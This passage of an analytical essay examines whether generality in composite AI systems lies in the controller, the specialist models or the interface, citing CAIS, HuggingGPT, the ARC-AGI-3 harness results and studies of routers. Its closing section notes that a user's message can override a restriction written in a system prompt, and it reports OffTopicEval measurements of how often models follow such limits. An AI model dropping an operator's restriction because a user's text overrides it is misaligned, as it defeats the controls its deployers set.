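Even if the services stay separate, something has to combine them for new tasks, and Ngo thinks this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world. If so, much of the generality would be in the overseer. Drexler gives a partial answer in his report. He argues that the work of coordinating a chemical plant has only limited overlap with the knowledge that its chemists, engineers and accountants need. Ngo expects Drexler to say that the overseer would also consist of limited services. If so, their actual disagreement is about whether such an overseer could compete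 with a unified one.

Later experiments give both Drexler and Ngo some support. The small controllers in ToolOrchestra and the Conductor directed models that had far more knowledge than they did, so a coordinator doesn't need its workers' expertise, as Drexler expected. But both controllers were general language models, as Ngo would have expected, and neither experiment shows that a narrow coordinator could interpret any request it received.

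Shah agrees with Drexler that services will come first but expects unified systems to replace them gradually, given enough data and computing power. He bases this on the history of deep learning, where training one system to do a whole task has usually worked better than building one from designed parts. Drexler replied by email that unified systems seem simpler and more flexible only because their mechanisms are hidden.

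A reader of Shah's summary suggested an intermediate case in which several services, such as keyboard correction and translation, share one language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah answered that the shared model would become harder for people to interpret and the services more integrated. Developers could keep integrating the services until they were in effect one model with several outputs, and it is hard to say when they would stop being a set.

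In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues more generally that AIs that only compute answers for people ("tools") will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than AIs that act on their own and learn how to learn ("agents"). Another reader of Shah's summary raised the essay as an objection to CAIS, though it wasn't written as one. Shah replied that, as he recalled the essay, part of an agent's advantage is that it can improve its own thinking, and that CAIS has separate services for making such improvements.

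Whether a system is a tool or an agent is also a separate question from whether it consists of one model or many. A collection of services can include robots that act, and a company can restrict a single general model to giving advice. Branwen's argument therefore counts against CAIS mainly if dividing a system into services stops it from learning from the results of its actions.

Wei Dai, in the same discussion, asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. A narrow service could easily miss what is new about the technology, because there is little data to train it on and past technologies may be a poor guide. A general reasoner might notice what is new, but it could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah admitted that he had no detailed answer. Dai's example is a problem for the claim that narrow services can be adaptable together,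 because the development services need examples or a simulation to learn from, and the newest problems have the fewest examples.

### Ten thousand specialists and a switchboard

A thought experiment can separate what a large pool of specialist models provides from what a controller provides. In it, a switchboard that contains no language model connects users to 10,000 specialists, each with a fixed number in a directory. A user who wants to identify a bird from its song dials 4,113, sends a recording and receives the name of a species.

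The switchboard covers 10,000 kinds of task, more than 400 times as many as the 24 on HuggingGPT's list. Each specialist can do only one of them, while the whole system can do them all, so the argument from the whole applies fully. But the switchboard can't adapt to do anything that isn't in its directory. Someone who measures generality by coverage should still call it general. I expect most people would hesitate to, and those who do must think that generality requires more than a long list of abilities.

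Users could get more out of the switchboard by sending one specialist's output to another. There are 100 million ordered pairs of specialists, so if only one pair in a thousand did something useful, that would add 100,000 tasks. But the users would have to find those pairs and plan the sequence, so the adaptability would belong to the users and the switchboard together.

Adding the vector search that Drexler describes means that users no longer need the directory, and the switchboard can handle wording that its makers never saw. The switchboard still sends each request to a single specialist. Unless someone sets a minimum similarity, it sends a request that fits no specialist to the nearest one, which may return a confident but useless answer.

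Adding a language model as controller makes a much greater difference. The system can now interpret an unfamiliar request, break it into steps and choose a sequence of models that nobody planned. It can also explain that no specialist fits. But the controller can't make up for every missing specialist. If nobody has connected a model for bird songs and the controller can't process sound, the system can't identify a bird from a recording of its song.

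Which part seems to make the system general depends on the order in which the parts are added. The controller seems responsible when it is added to existing specialists, because the system becomes adaptable at that point. But a language model that handles only text gains thousands of abilities when someone connects it to the specialists, which then seem responsible. The Shapley value removes this dependence on order by averaging each part's contribution over all possible orders.

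Even before it is connected to the specialists, though, the language model can handle unfamiliar requests about many subjects, as long as they need only text, while the switchboard can't handle an unfamiliar request about anything. If generality requires both coverage and adaptability, the language model has some of each on its own, and the 10,000 specialists have only coverage.

The set of models could also grow to meet new demands without a language model if the switchboard included a program that trains a new specialist whenever a user supplies enough labeled examples. But adapting this way would require a person to notice the gap, define the task and collect the examples.

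### A cancer agent with narrow tools

Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent for Clinical Decision-Making in Oncology*, built a system whose image models were narrow. GPT-4 was the controller, and its tools included models that examine slides of tumor tissue for mutations in the genes KRAS and BRAF and for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. All three can affect the choice of treatment. Another model, MedSAM, outlines structures in medical scans. The agent could also use a calculator, search the web, PubMed and a database of cancer mutations, and consult a collection of medical guidelines.

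The researchers tested the agent on 20 realistic but simulated patient cases that combined text with images. The agent could, for example, judge whether a tumor had grown by having MedSAM outline it on an earlier and a later scan, then using the calculator to compare the areas. It could also check a tissue slide for a mutation and look up which drugs target that mutation. GPT-4 decided which of these steps each case needed and combined the results into a recommendation.

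The agent correctly made 56 of the 64 tool calls the cases required, or 87.5 percent. Its conclusions were correct 91.0 percent of the time, and it cited the relevant guidelines accurately 75.5 percent of the time. The researchers listed 109 points that good answers should contain. The agent's answers included 87.2 percent of them, while those of GPT-4 alone included 30.3 percent.

GPT-4 could discuss what a mutation means for treatment, but it relied on a mutation detector to find one. The detector estimates how likely a mutation is but can't recommend a treatment. Neither could have produced the full recommendation alone, which fits the premises about parts and wholes well.

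However, the image models may not account for the whole increase from 30.3 to 87.2 percent, because GPT-4 alone also lacked the search tools and the guidelines. Testing the agent with everything except the image models would have shown how much they contributed. The cases were also ones in which the tools were useful, so the increase would probably be smaller for a typical set of medical questions.

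The experiment shows that narrow models can supply findings that a general model lacks. It does not show that the whole system was general in a wide sense, because all the cases concerned cancer and the researchers had chosen tools to suit them. Only GPT-4 could have moved on to a question about heart disease or tax law.

### The Virtual Lab

People chose the tools for the cancer agent, but in *The Virtual Lab of AI Agents Designs New SARS-CoV-2 Nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025), language models made that choice. The goal was to design nanobodies, which are small proteins derived from antibodies, that would attach to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19.

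The agents were copies of one language model, GPT-4o, with different instructions. A lead agent, the "principal investigator", held a series of meetings with agents in the roles of an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine learning specialist. Another agent criticized their proposals. The work was divided like this:

| Work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal and the meeting agendas | Human researchers |
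| Choosing the scientific roles on the team | The lead agent |
| Deciding to modify four known nanobodies instead of inventing new ones | The agents |
| Choosing the protein tools and planning how to combine them | The agents |
| Scoring possible mutations | ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences |
| Predicting how a nanobody and the virus protein fit together | AlphaFold-Multimer |
| Estimating how strongly they bind | Rosetta, a protein modeling program |
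| Making and testing the proteins | Human researchers |

The process produced 92 designs. More than 90 percent of them yielded soluble protein in the laboratory, a basic requirement for using them. Two showed improved binding to one of the recent variants, JN.1 or KP.3, and still bound strongly to the original form of the virus. This is a promising early result, but strong binding in a laboratory doesn't show that a protein would work as a treatment.

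The Virtual Lab's agents did something like the work of Drexler's development services when they combined existing services into a new one, a process for redesigning nanobodies that nobody had given them. This makes the Virtual Lab a better example of adaptability than the cancer agent. But the adaptability came from a general language model that had learned about the protein tools in training. The tools themselves, ESM, AlphaFold-Multimer and Rosetta, did the same jobs they would have done for a human biologist.

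The protein tools were still essential to the agents' plan, because each design's ranking depended on scores from those tools. The laboratory tested the output of only one process, so its results don't show how much worse the designs would have been with other tools, or whether a human expert would have picked the same three tools. The results support a division in which the general model decides what to do and the specialists supply knowledge about proteins, but they don't show how much each contributed to the success.

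### One model in place of many

The argument that generality belongs to the whole set depends on each model doing work the others can't, and developers keep building models that can do several of these jobs. A single model can now answer questions about a picture and draw a new version of it, which covers much of what Visual ChatGPT needed 22 image models for. General models can also do some physical control. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

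In 2023, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas one language model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this weakened but did not refute his argument that a unified system would be too complex to build. He also thought that generality makes specialization easier, and pointed out that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training or instructions, and connect them to other models and tools.

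That version of CAIS is quite different from a collection of narrow parts. If one general model provides 50 narrow services, each under its own set of instructions, removing 49 of the services would leave a model that could provide all 50 again. The premise that no part can do the full range is then false, even though a diagram would show 50 separate boxes.

Visual ChatGPT's controller could not draw in 2023, even though a later model has absorbed that ability. The argument that generality belongs to the whole set of models therefore has to be made again for each system, and its conclusion may no longer hold when a company replaces the controller.

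Some specialists are still useful in 2026, but not always for reasons that support the argument. A specialist supports the premise only if it does something the general model can't do at all, or can't do well enough to be useful. The object detector in Saini and Bishwas's system is there partly for its speed, which may be decisive for live video. For a single photo, though, it adds no new ability, because a language model with vision could do the same job.

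The mutation detectors and AlphaFold-Multimer seem to have been specialists of that kind when researchers used them. Both learned from data very different from ordinary text and pictures, so general models may take longer to absorb their abilities. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far behind current models, so the results from 2025 can't show how large the gap is now. Measuring it would require testing today's general models on the same slides and protein sequences without the specialists.

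Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Monoliths* that specialists will keep their advantage because no single model can be the best at everything. They compare improving one model for every purpose to making a general practitioner perform brain surgery. In their proposal, "judges" would assess thousands of existing models and a router would send each request to the most suitable one. Many of these researchers work at Martian, a company that develops such routers.

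Part of the case comes from David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that total output is highest when each producer specializes in what it does relatively best, even if one producer is better at everything. The theory depends on the best producer having limited time, but a general model can run in as many copies as its owner will pay for, so for AI the argument is mostly about cost. The argument about repairs is stronger. Correcting a specialist leaves the other models unchanged, whereas retraining one large model to fix a weakness can make it worse at something else. This is a reason to maintain a set of models, but it doesn't show that the set can do anything a single model can't, and the proposed set also includes general models.

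Even a single model may have specialized parts inside it. Drexler describes a translation system from 2017 in which one component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks. Nobody assigned these networks their jobs, but during training they came to specialize in particular features of grammar and meaning. He argues that putting a complex task inside one model reproduces the division of labor there and makes it harder to see. On this view, absorption moves the set of specialists inside the model, and generality still belongs to the whole. This view has the same problem that Ngo raised using the lobes of the brain. If any internal part counts as a specialist, every general system is a set of narrow parts, and the claim no longer distinguishes HuggingGPT from GPT-6.2 Astra.

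Kriuk argues that absorption has a limit, because making models larger only produces "broader narrow intelligence". A model's structure stays fixed whatever the problem. A large language model doesn't turn into a decision tree, a simple chain of yes-or-no tests, when a problem suits one better. A controller with a decision tree in its pool can call it, so a varied pool offers a kind of flexibility that a single network lacks. But a language model that can write programs can also build the decision tree when the problem arises, as long as it has somewhere outside itself to run the code.

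## The case that generality belongs to the interface

Shen and colleagues built HuggingGPT on the observation that a person can summarize in words what an AI model does. If a language model can read these summaries, they argued, language can be a "generic interface" between it and other models. Developers can add a new object detector as soon as someone describes it, without retraining any model. The main alternative in 2023 was to train a single model on both text and images. Wu and colleagues avoided this for Visual ChatGPT because it would take so much data and computing power, and because developers might have to start again to add video or sound.

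An argument for locating generality in the interface could start from the same observation:

1. A controller can use any model that someone can describe to it in words.
2. It can't use a model that nobody has described or connected to it.
3. Engineers can replace the controller or any specialist and keep the same interface.
4. The system's generality therefore belongs to the interface.

Shen and colleagues defend only something like the first premise, and it needs qualifying. HuggingGPT can add another object detector from a description alone, but its plans can use only 24 types of task, so an engineer would have to extend the list to add a model for any other type of task. The third premise is true, but it doesn't favor the interface over the controller, because engineers can also keep a controller and replace its interface, as they did when they replaced each system's own call format with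 the Model Context Protocol.

### Generic and task-specific interfaces

A *generic* interface works the same way whatever the task is, while a *task-specific* one contains its designer's knowledge of a particular task. The Model Context Protocol is mostly generic, because it specifies how to describe and call a tool but not what any tool is for.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles and games, published an extreme example of a task-specific interface. This "harness" gets a perfect score on all 25 of the foundation's public games by replaying moves that people made (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A language model connected to it would contribute nothing, and the harness would be useless for any other game.

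Most interfaces are partly generic and partly task-specific. Visual ChatGPT's rule for naming files applies to any picture, but the sample phrases in its tool descriptions anticipate particular requests. Only the generic part can support the claim that generality belongs to the interface. If an interface helps because its designer already knew how to do the task, it helps only with tasks the designer foresaw. Trying an interface on tasks its designers never saw is therefore one way to find out how generic it is.

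### Describing tools in words

Wu and colleagues removed parts of Visual ChatGPT's prompts to find out what each part did. The names of the tools mattered most. Without a clear name, ChatGPT kept guessing until it found a tool that existed or ran into an error. When they left out the explanation of when to use a tool, ChatGPT treated a request to change a picture's style as a request to replace something in it. Without the input format, it passed on the wrong inputs. Removing the worked example did no harm in the case they tried, because ChatGPT could work out how to use the tool from the conversation. Wu and colleagues report example conversations but no success rates, so it is unclear how often these failures happen.

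In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of tool descriptions by giving GPT-3.5 the tools' documentation, worked examples of their use, both, or neither. In one test, the model had 20 image tools for judging whether a statement about two images was true. It got 0 percent right with neither documentation nor examples and 63.4 percent with documentation alone, about the same as with 12 worked examples. Documentation raised the score from 84.1 to 92.7 percent on mathematics questions about tables, but only from 78.3 to 79.9 percent on science questions.

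GPT-3.5 might already have known some of these tools from its training data. To rule this out, Hsieh and colleagues renamed 200 commands for Google's cloud services, so that a command to `create` a virtual machine became one to `make` it. Documentation again helped far more than examples, which couldn't cover so many commands. The researchers also described several newly released image models to the controller. Without being shown how, it combined them to track objects through a video, much as the program Track Anything had just done. These last cases are demonstrations, but together with the measurements they give the first premise good support.

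However, the descriptions have to be good. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, found that the quality of a tool's description affects how likely a language model is to select it. Most of the servers had at least one flaw in their descriptions, and about 73 percent had repeated tool names. The repeated names are probably a serious problem, given how much names mattered in Visual ChatGPT.

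### More varied examples for HuggingGPT

When Shen and colleagues varied the worked examples in HuggingGPT's prompt, they tested requests whose steps branch and join as well as requests for a single task. The table gives the planning scores:

| Task types in the examples | GPT-3.5, single task | GPT-4, single task | GPT-3.5, branching | GPT-4, branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.31 | 65.59 | 43.42 | 53.96 |
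| 6 | 51.31 | 66.83 | 58.51 | 64.34 |
| 10 | 52.83 | 67.52 | 64.24 | 66.90 |

The single-task scores suggest that a better controller depends less on its examples, but on branching requests GPT-4 still gained 13 points when its examples covered more task types. GPT-3.5 with ten task types in its examples even outperformed GPT-4 with two, so rewriting the prompt had a larger effect than replacing the controller.

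This is evidence that the interface matters, but not that a generic interface matters. The examples show tasks from HuggingGPT's own list, so they give the controller some of the engineers' knowledge about which requests to expect and how to label them. The number of examples made little difference once there were more than four.

### A test with no specialists

The clearest measurements of what a harness contributes come from a 2026 dispute over the foundation's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. In these tests, a single language model plays simple video games, and researchers change the harness around it. Because there are no specialist models, the results isolate the effect of the harness but can't show how well language connects a controller to other models.

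Each game appears on a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal, and the designers tried to make every game unlike the others and unlike existing video games. The benchmark therefore tests adaptability more than coverage. Its score depends on how many actions the player needs for each level:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

- *h* is the number of actions that a typical successful human player needed.
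- *a* is the number of actions that the AI needed.

An AI that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets (10/100)², or 1 percent. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and very efficient play can earn slightly over 100 percent on a level, but the total can't exceed 100 percent.

Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the games, then tried those harnesses on public games that the researchers hadn't seen. The Duke harness, one of those they built, lets the model write and run code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on a version of the game TR87 with only a minimal prompt, and 97.1 percent with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent in both setups.

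The harness succeeded on TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, but failed on another unfamiliar game. It was therefore partly general, although *ARC-AGI-3* presents the results as clear evidence that success with an engineered harness doesn't carry over to unseen games.

For its official scores, the foundation decided to give every model the same short prompt, let it read its own earlier replies, and add no other harness. It wanted to measure the AI's intelligence, not that of the people who had prepared it for the test. Even this setup needs a minimal harness, because a program has to show the model the screen and carry out its moves. In the first results, published in spring 2026, no model scored above 0.5 percent.

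### Two memory settings

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official harness understated what its model GPT-5.6 Sol could do because it discarded too much information. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and short notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI used a setting that keeps the reasoning and another, *compaction*, that summarizes a long record instead of cutting off its beginning.

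On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The official score of 7.8 percent is for the "semi-private" games, which the foundation uses to test models but does not publish. Some accounts compare the 38.3 percent with that score, which wrongly makes the increase look almost fivefold.

The same mismatch affects a comparison between companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent, which also appears to be a semi-private score. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the published results that Opus 5 scored 40.7 percent on the public games with the official harness, which puts it slightly ahead. Converting scores from one set to the other isn't safe either. The foundation's April paper describes the public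 games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

According to The Decoder, François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, replied that he would accept general-purpose settings that are "available to all API users" and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He would not accept harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. This is essentially the distinction between generic and task-specific interfaces, and OpenAI's two settings are generic. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies' models could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if the foundation clearly reported the settings and costs.

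### Why ARC Prize reports two scores

By September 2026, the foundation was testing models in both ways. Its Standard harness is the minimal one, in which the model keeps whatever notes it chooses to write in its replies. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each company built for its own models, including preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games, in percent:

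| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are the best scores with each harness, but at different levels of reasoning effort. At the same effort level, the gap is still at least 35.9 points. With the Provider Adapter, the score hardly changed with the amount of reasoning. The model scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning turned off, when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so compaction or some other feature of that harness must also have helped a great deal.

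The foundation reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes the models easier to compare. The foundation also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that interface. The Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it, which is closer to how people use the model.

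But giving every model the same harness doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in context, so a harness that deletes that reasoning may hurt their performance more than it hurts the performance of models trained differently.

Preserved reasoning may also not belong to the interface, because OpenAI's servers store it and the foundation can't read it. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas for harnesses will keep moving into the models that companies sell. Step-by-step reasoning began as a way of prompting GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. The line between controller and interface may therefore shift from year to year, even if the whole system works in much the same way.

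### Seeing and remembering

Han and colleagues changed the harness around GPT-5.6 Sol one step at a time. Each row of the table adds something to the row above it, and the scores are for the public games:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with the screen as rows of numbers | 13.33 |
| Screen as an image | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 |
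| Two files for the model's notes | 70.05 |
| Every past screen stored, for the model to inspect when it wants | 94.10 |
| Exact colors of chosen pixels | 99.00 |

The model never changed, but its score went from 13 percent to almost perfect. Showing the screen as an image added 34 points to the minimal harness but almost nothing to the complete one, where rows of numbers worked about as well but used many more tokens. The second row therefore does not establish that text is a poor interface for a game. Lewontin's objection applies here too, since the effect of one part of the harness depends on the others.

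This harness, VISTA, doesn't contain the rules of any game. Han and colleagues also used it, with minimal changes, on 44 browser games and 39 visual tracking problems, where GPT-5.6 Sol again did much better than with a minimal harness. VISTA therefore seems generic, at least for tasks that a model can do by looking at a screen.

*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested memory in a simpler setting than a game. A low-cost OpenAI model was given a fact early in a short episode and later needed it to choose among ten options. With a harness that kept the full record, the model was right in all 200 episodes. With one that dropped the early part, it was right in 15, about what guessing would produce. But when the episode offered a way to look up the fact again, the model used it and was right in all 200. A small Claude model also succeeded when it could look the fact up and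 failed when it couldn't. A controller can therefore work around a harness that drops information, but only if the information is still available somewhere.

Lencevicius also tried to identify which features of the Provider Adapter account for its advantage, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The average score was 9.2 with the Standard harness and 71.8 with the Provider Adapter. Replacing deletion with summaries alone raised the average to 63.1, but removing the invitation to take notes lowered it to 36.3. These intermediate figures are unreliable because each rests on one run per game, and two runs of the same game with the same harness scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius had also chosen games on which the Provider Adapter was known to help.

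A harness can help a model in ways other than giving it long-term memory. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that lets a model write programs, start copies of itself, and keep notes and skills for later sessions. It reports an increase on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 95.5 percent, but cautions that the lower figure is a published score and not a controlled comparison. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested the same harness with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 65.8 percent of levels with the harness and 25.8 percent without it. Erasing what the harness had stored made no difference, so the study attributes the improvement to the harness's "way of playing, not what it keeps".

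Some tasks depend much less on the harness. When Karten and colleagues had AI agents look for faster ways to train a small language model, the choice of harness had little effect on the final results compared with random variation between runs.

### One harness, several controllers

An interface that works for any task may still suit some controllers better than others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models in four harnesses on three sets of computer tasks. The table gives the scores of three of those models on 63 difficult command-line tasks, in percent:

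| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | 17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | 11.1 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | 28.6 |

Claude was 8 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but 30 points behind it in PI. Claude, GPT-6 Astra and a third model each did best in a different harness. For most of the models, the best harness also varied between sets of tasks.

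Much of this seems to depend on what happens after a mistake. OpenHands ends a run when a model repeats the same failing action. Across the three sets of tasks, it ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can leave the model waiting indefinitely. GPT-6 Astra usually set its own time limits, which may be why it did well with PI.

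These results weaken the third premise. Engineers can keep an interface and replace the controller, but they can't assume the interface will be as useful to the new controller. A company that replaced GPT-6 Astra with Claude in PI would halve its score on these tasks, and someone who looked only at that system might wrongly blame the model.

### Whether an interface can be general alone

Neither an interface nor a controller can do anything by itself. Tool descriptions can't choose a tool, and a harness that only displays a game can't play it, which is the obvious objection to locating generality in the interface. But without a harness, GPT-6 Astra couldn't see the screen or make a move, so it would score zero on every game. If the harness retains too little information, even a capable model may have to guess, as in Lencevicius's experiment.

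The reply is right that the system needs both parts, but they contribute differently when a task is new. Nobody gives the player the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game, and a generic harness doesn't contain them, so the model has to discover them. The harness preserves the model's own reasoning about what it has discovered. Similarly, Hsieh and colleagues could add new tools by supplying documentation because GPT-3.5 could read it and work out a plan. A telephone switchboard could store the same text but couldn't use it to plan, so language is a generic interface only when the system receiving it understands language.

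Designers can build their own knowledge of a task into the interface so that the model has less to work out, but this makes the interface less generic. It can also make the model perform worse. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the competition's first milestone prize with a small open model and a deliberately simple harness. The team found that the model played worse with handcrafted tools than when it improvised.

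The case for the interface is more convincing as a claim that the interface limits how much of a controller's adaptability the system can use. GPT-5.6 Sol could learn nearly all of the public games, but it seemed barely able to play them with the official harness. A poor interface can make a general model look narrow, and the improvement from a better interface is easy to mistake for a new ability.

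With specialists in the pool, the interface also connects the controller to abilities the controller lacks, such as drawing in Visual ChatGPT, a role that the games don't test. The more easily the interface accepts new models, the more of these abilities the system can add. This openness is also a kind of generality, though it lies in what the system could come to do rather than in what the interface can do itself.

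## When a component counts as narrow

The arguments for the controller, the pool and the interface all rely on calling some components narrow. A depth estimator is easy to classify as narrow because it does one thing in any system. A large language model that a company uses only to sort customer complaints is harder to classify, because it could do thousands of other things.

Someone who calls a component narrow may mean any of four things:

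- *Training*: its developers trained it for one task or a small family of tasks.
- *Format*: it accepts one fixed kind of input and returns one fixed kind of output.
- *Ability*: on its own and without further training, it can do only a small set of tasks.
- *Role*: the system around it uses it for only one job.

Aguirre defines narrow AI by a combination of training and ability, and offers a second definition based on predictability. A chess program may play a move that no human could have foreseen, but it will do nothing except play chess. Predictability in this sense is close to ability, since it concerns the range of things a program does and not how well it does them.

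### Six components, four readings

The table applies each reading to six components:

| Component | Training | Format | Ability | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Protein-structure predictor | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Chess engine | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Small classifier that only picks which model to call | General, then narrow | Any text in, one choice out | Narrow | Narrow |
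| 8-billion-parameter language model trained only to direct others | General, then narrow | General | General | Disputed |
| Large general model with a prompt that limits it to one task | General | General | General | Narrow |

Object detectors and protein-structure predictors are ordinary specialists. An object detector takes a picture and returns labeled boxes. A protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and returns the protein's shape. AlphaFold works for a huge variety of proteins, and biologists use its results for many purposes, so a narrow component can still be widely useful.

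The same classifications apply to the chess engine, but some engines were never trained. Chollet cites Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of a system made up entirely of knowledge its designers built in. The training reading therefore has to cover what people wrote into a program as well as what it learned.

A definition of "narrow" also has to distinguish a trained model from the method that produced it. Aguirre lists MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, as general-purpose AI. MuZero's method is general enough to learn chess, Go and many video games, but each game took a separate training run. Each resulting model is narrow, since the one that plays chess can't play Go.

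### A classifier that picks a model

Most routers belong in the fourth row. *RouterEval* (2025), a benchmark for them, describes a router as essentially an "*m*-way classifier", where *m* is the number of models it can choose. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) uses BERT, a small language model that reads text but was not designed to write it. Trained on requests labeled with the best model for each, BERT returns a probability for every model in the pool.

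BERT is narrow in this router because it can output only a preference for one model over another. Its training alone doesn't make it narrow, since it first learned from a large amount of general text. But whatever it picked up about law or history can affect only that preference.

Other routers do the same job with very different models. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes four designs from RouteLLM, a project that trained routers to choose between a strong model and a weak one. One is a BERT classifier, and another uses Llama-3 8B, a general language model about as large as ToolOrchestra's controller. *EllieSQL* (2025) adds a layer to a small Qwen language model, and this layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for several ways of writing a database query. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026), a small language model gives each request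 a category, and a fixed rule then selects the model for that category.

In these designs, whether a component's format counts as narrow depends on where one draws the component's boundary. Removing BERT's output layer would not produce a chatbot, but removing the added layer from the Qwen model might recover a language model that can write. The extra training may have damaged that ability, though.

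According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), RouteLLM's routers also work with new pairs of strong and weak models without retraining. They do worse when the new models differ in quality on different questions than the old pair did. These routers adapt a little, but only within a single task, so they still count as narrow by ability.

### A small controller and a model with one job

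Orchestrator-8B, the controller from ToolOrchestra, can read and write any text. It was trained from Qwen3-8B, a general language model despite its low scores on hard questions. Further training can weaken skills that a model no longer uses, but training Orchestrator-8B to direct other models isn't a reason to expect that it lost most of its earlier skills.

Whether the directing language model counts as narrow is disputed, because the answer depends on how one describes its job. "Directing other models" includes splitting up requests on any subject, judging the specialists' results and writing the answer. If something that broad counts as one job, then "answering questions" does too, and every chatbot would count as narrow.

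The large general model in the last row has a clearly narrow role. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) describes a system that marks examples of 34 grammar concepts in text. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 did this with a prompt of 3,810 tokens that explained every concept. The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters on examples of this job, and it needed a prompt of only 375 tokens because it had learned the definitions. The two models had the same role, but GPT-5.4 could have switched to working on tax law with just a new prompt.

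### Why training is a poor guide

A model with a narrow training objective can be general. Some people call language models narrow because they are trained only to predict words. Aguirre considers this misleading because predicting text well takes many different abilities.

A narrow skill may require broad training. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks to tell whether the number of ones in 16 particular positions of a string of 64 ones and zeros was odd or even. None of the 40 networks trained on this task alone had learned it after 2 billion examples. When they added four easier tasks, each using 4 of the 16 positions, 27 of 40 networks learned the target task within the same number of examples. The networks could apparently solve the small problems first and combine the results.

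Michaud and colleagues describe their task as contrived, and they point out that self-driving cars do well without training on a broad collection of text. But they note that developers who want a model for one field today usually start with a general model and train it further. Only the last stage of such a model's training is specific to one task.

Ability seems the best basis for judging whether a component is itself narrow. Its training is only indirect evidence of its ability. Its role describes its place in the system, and can change while the component stays the same. Format is also useful because it can guarantee a limit. For example, we know without testing that a component that can return only one of five labels can't write a computer virus.

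### Restrictions in prompts and in weights

A prompt is part of a model's input. It can change what the model does with a request, but it doesn't change the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone who can edit the prompt can remove a restriction written in it, and a user's message, which also reaches the model as text, may override that restriction.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well models follow such restrictions. They wrote prompts for 21 single-purpose assistants. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and should not do and gave examples of refusals. They then asked the assistants plainly unrelated exam questions, such as a mathematics question for a medical appointment assistant. Llama-3.1 8B refused 25 percent of these questions, GPT-OSS 120B 80 percent, and Qwen-3 235B more than 99 percent.

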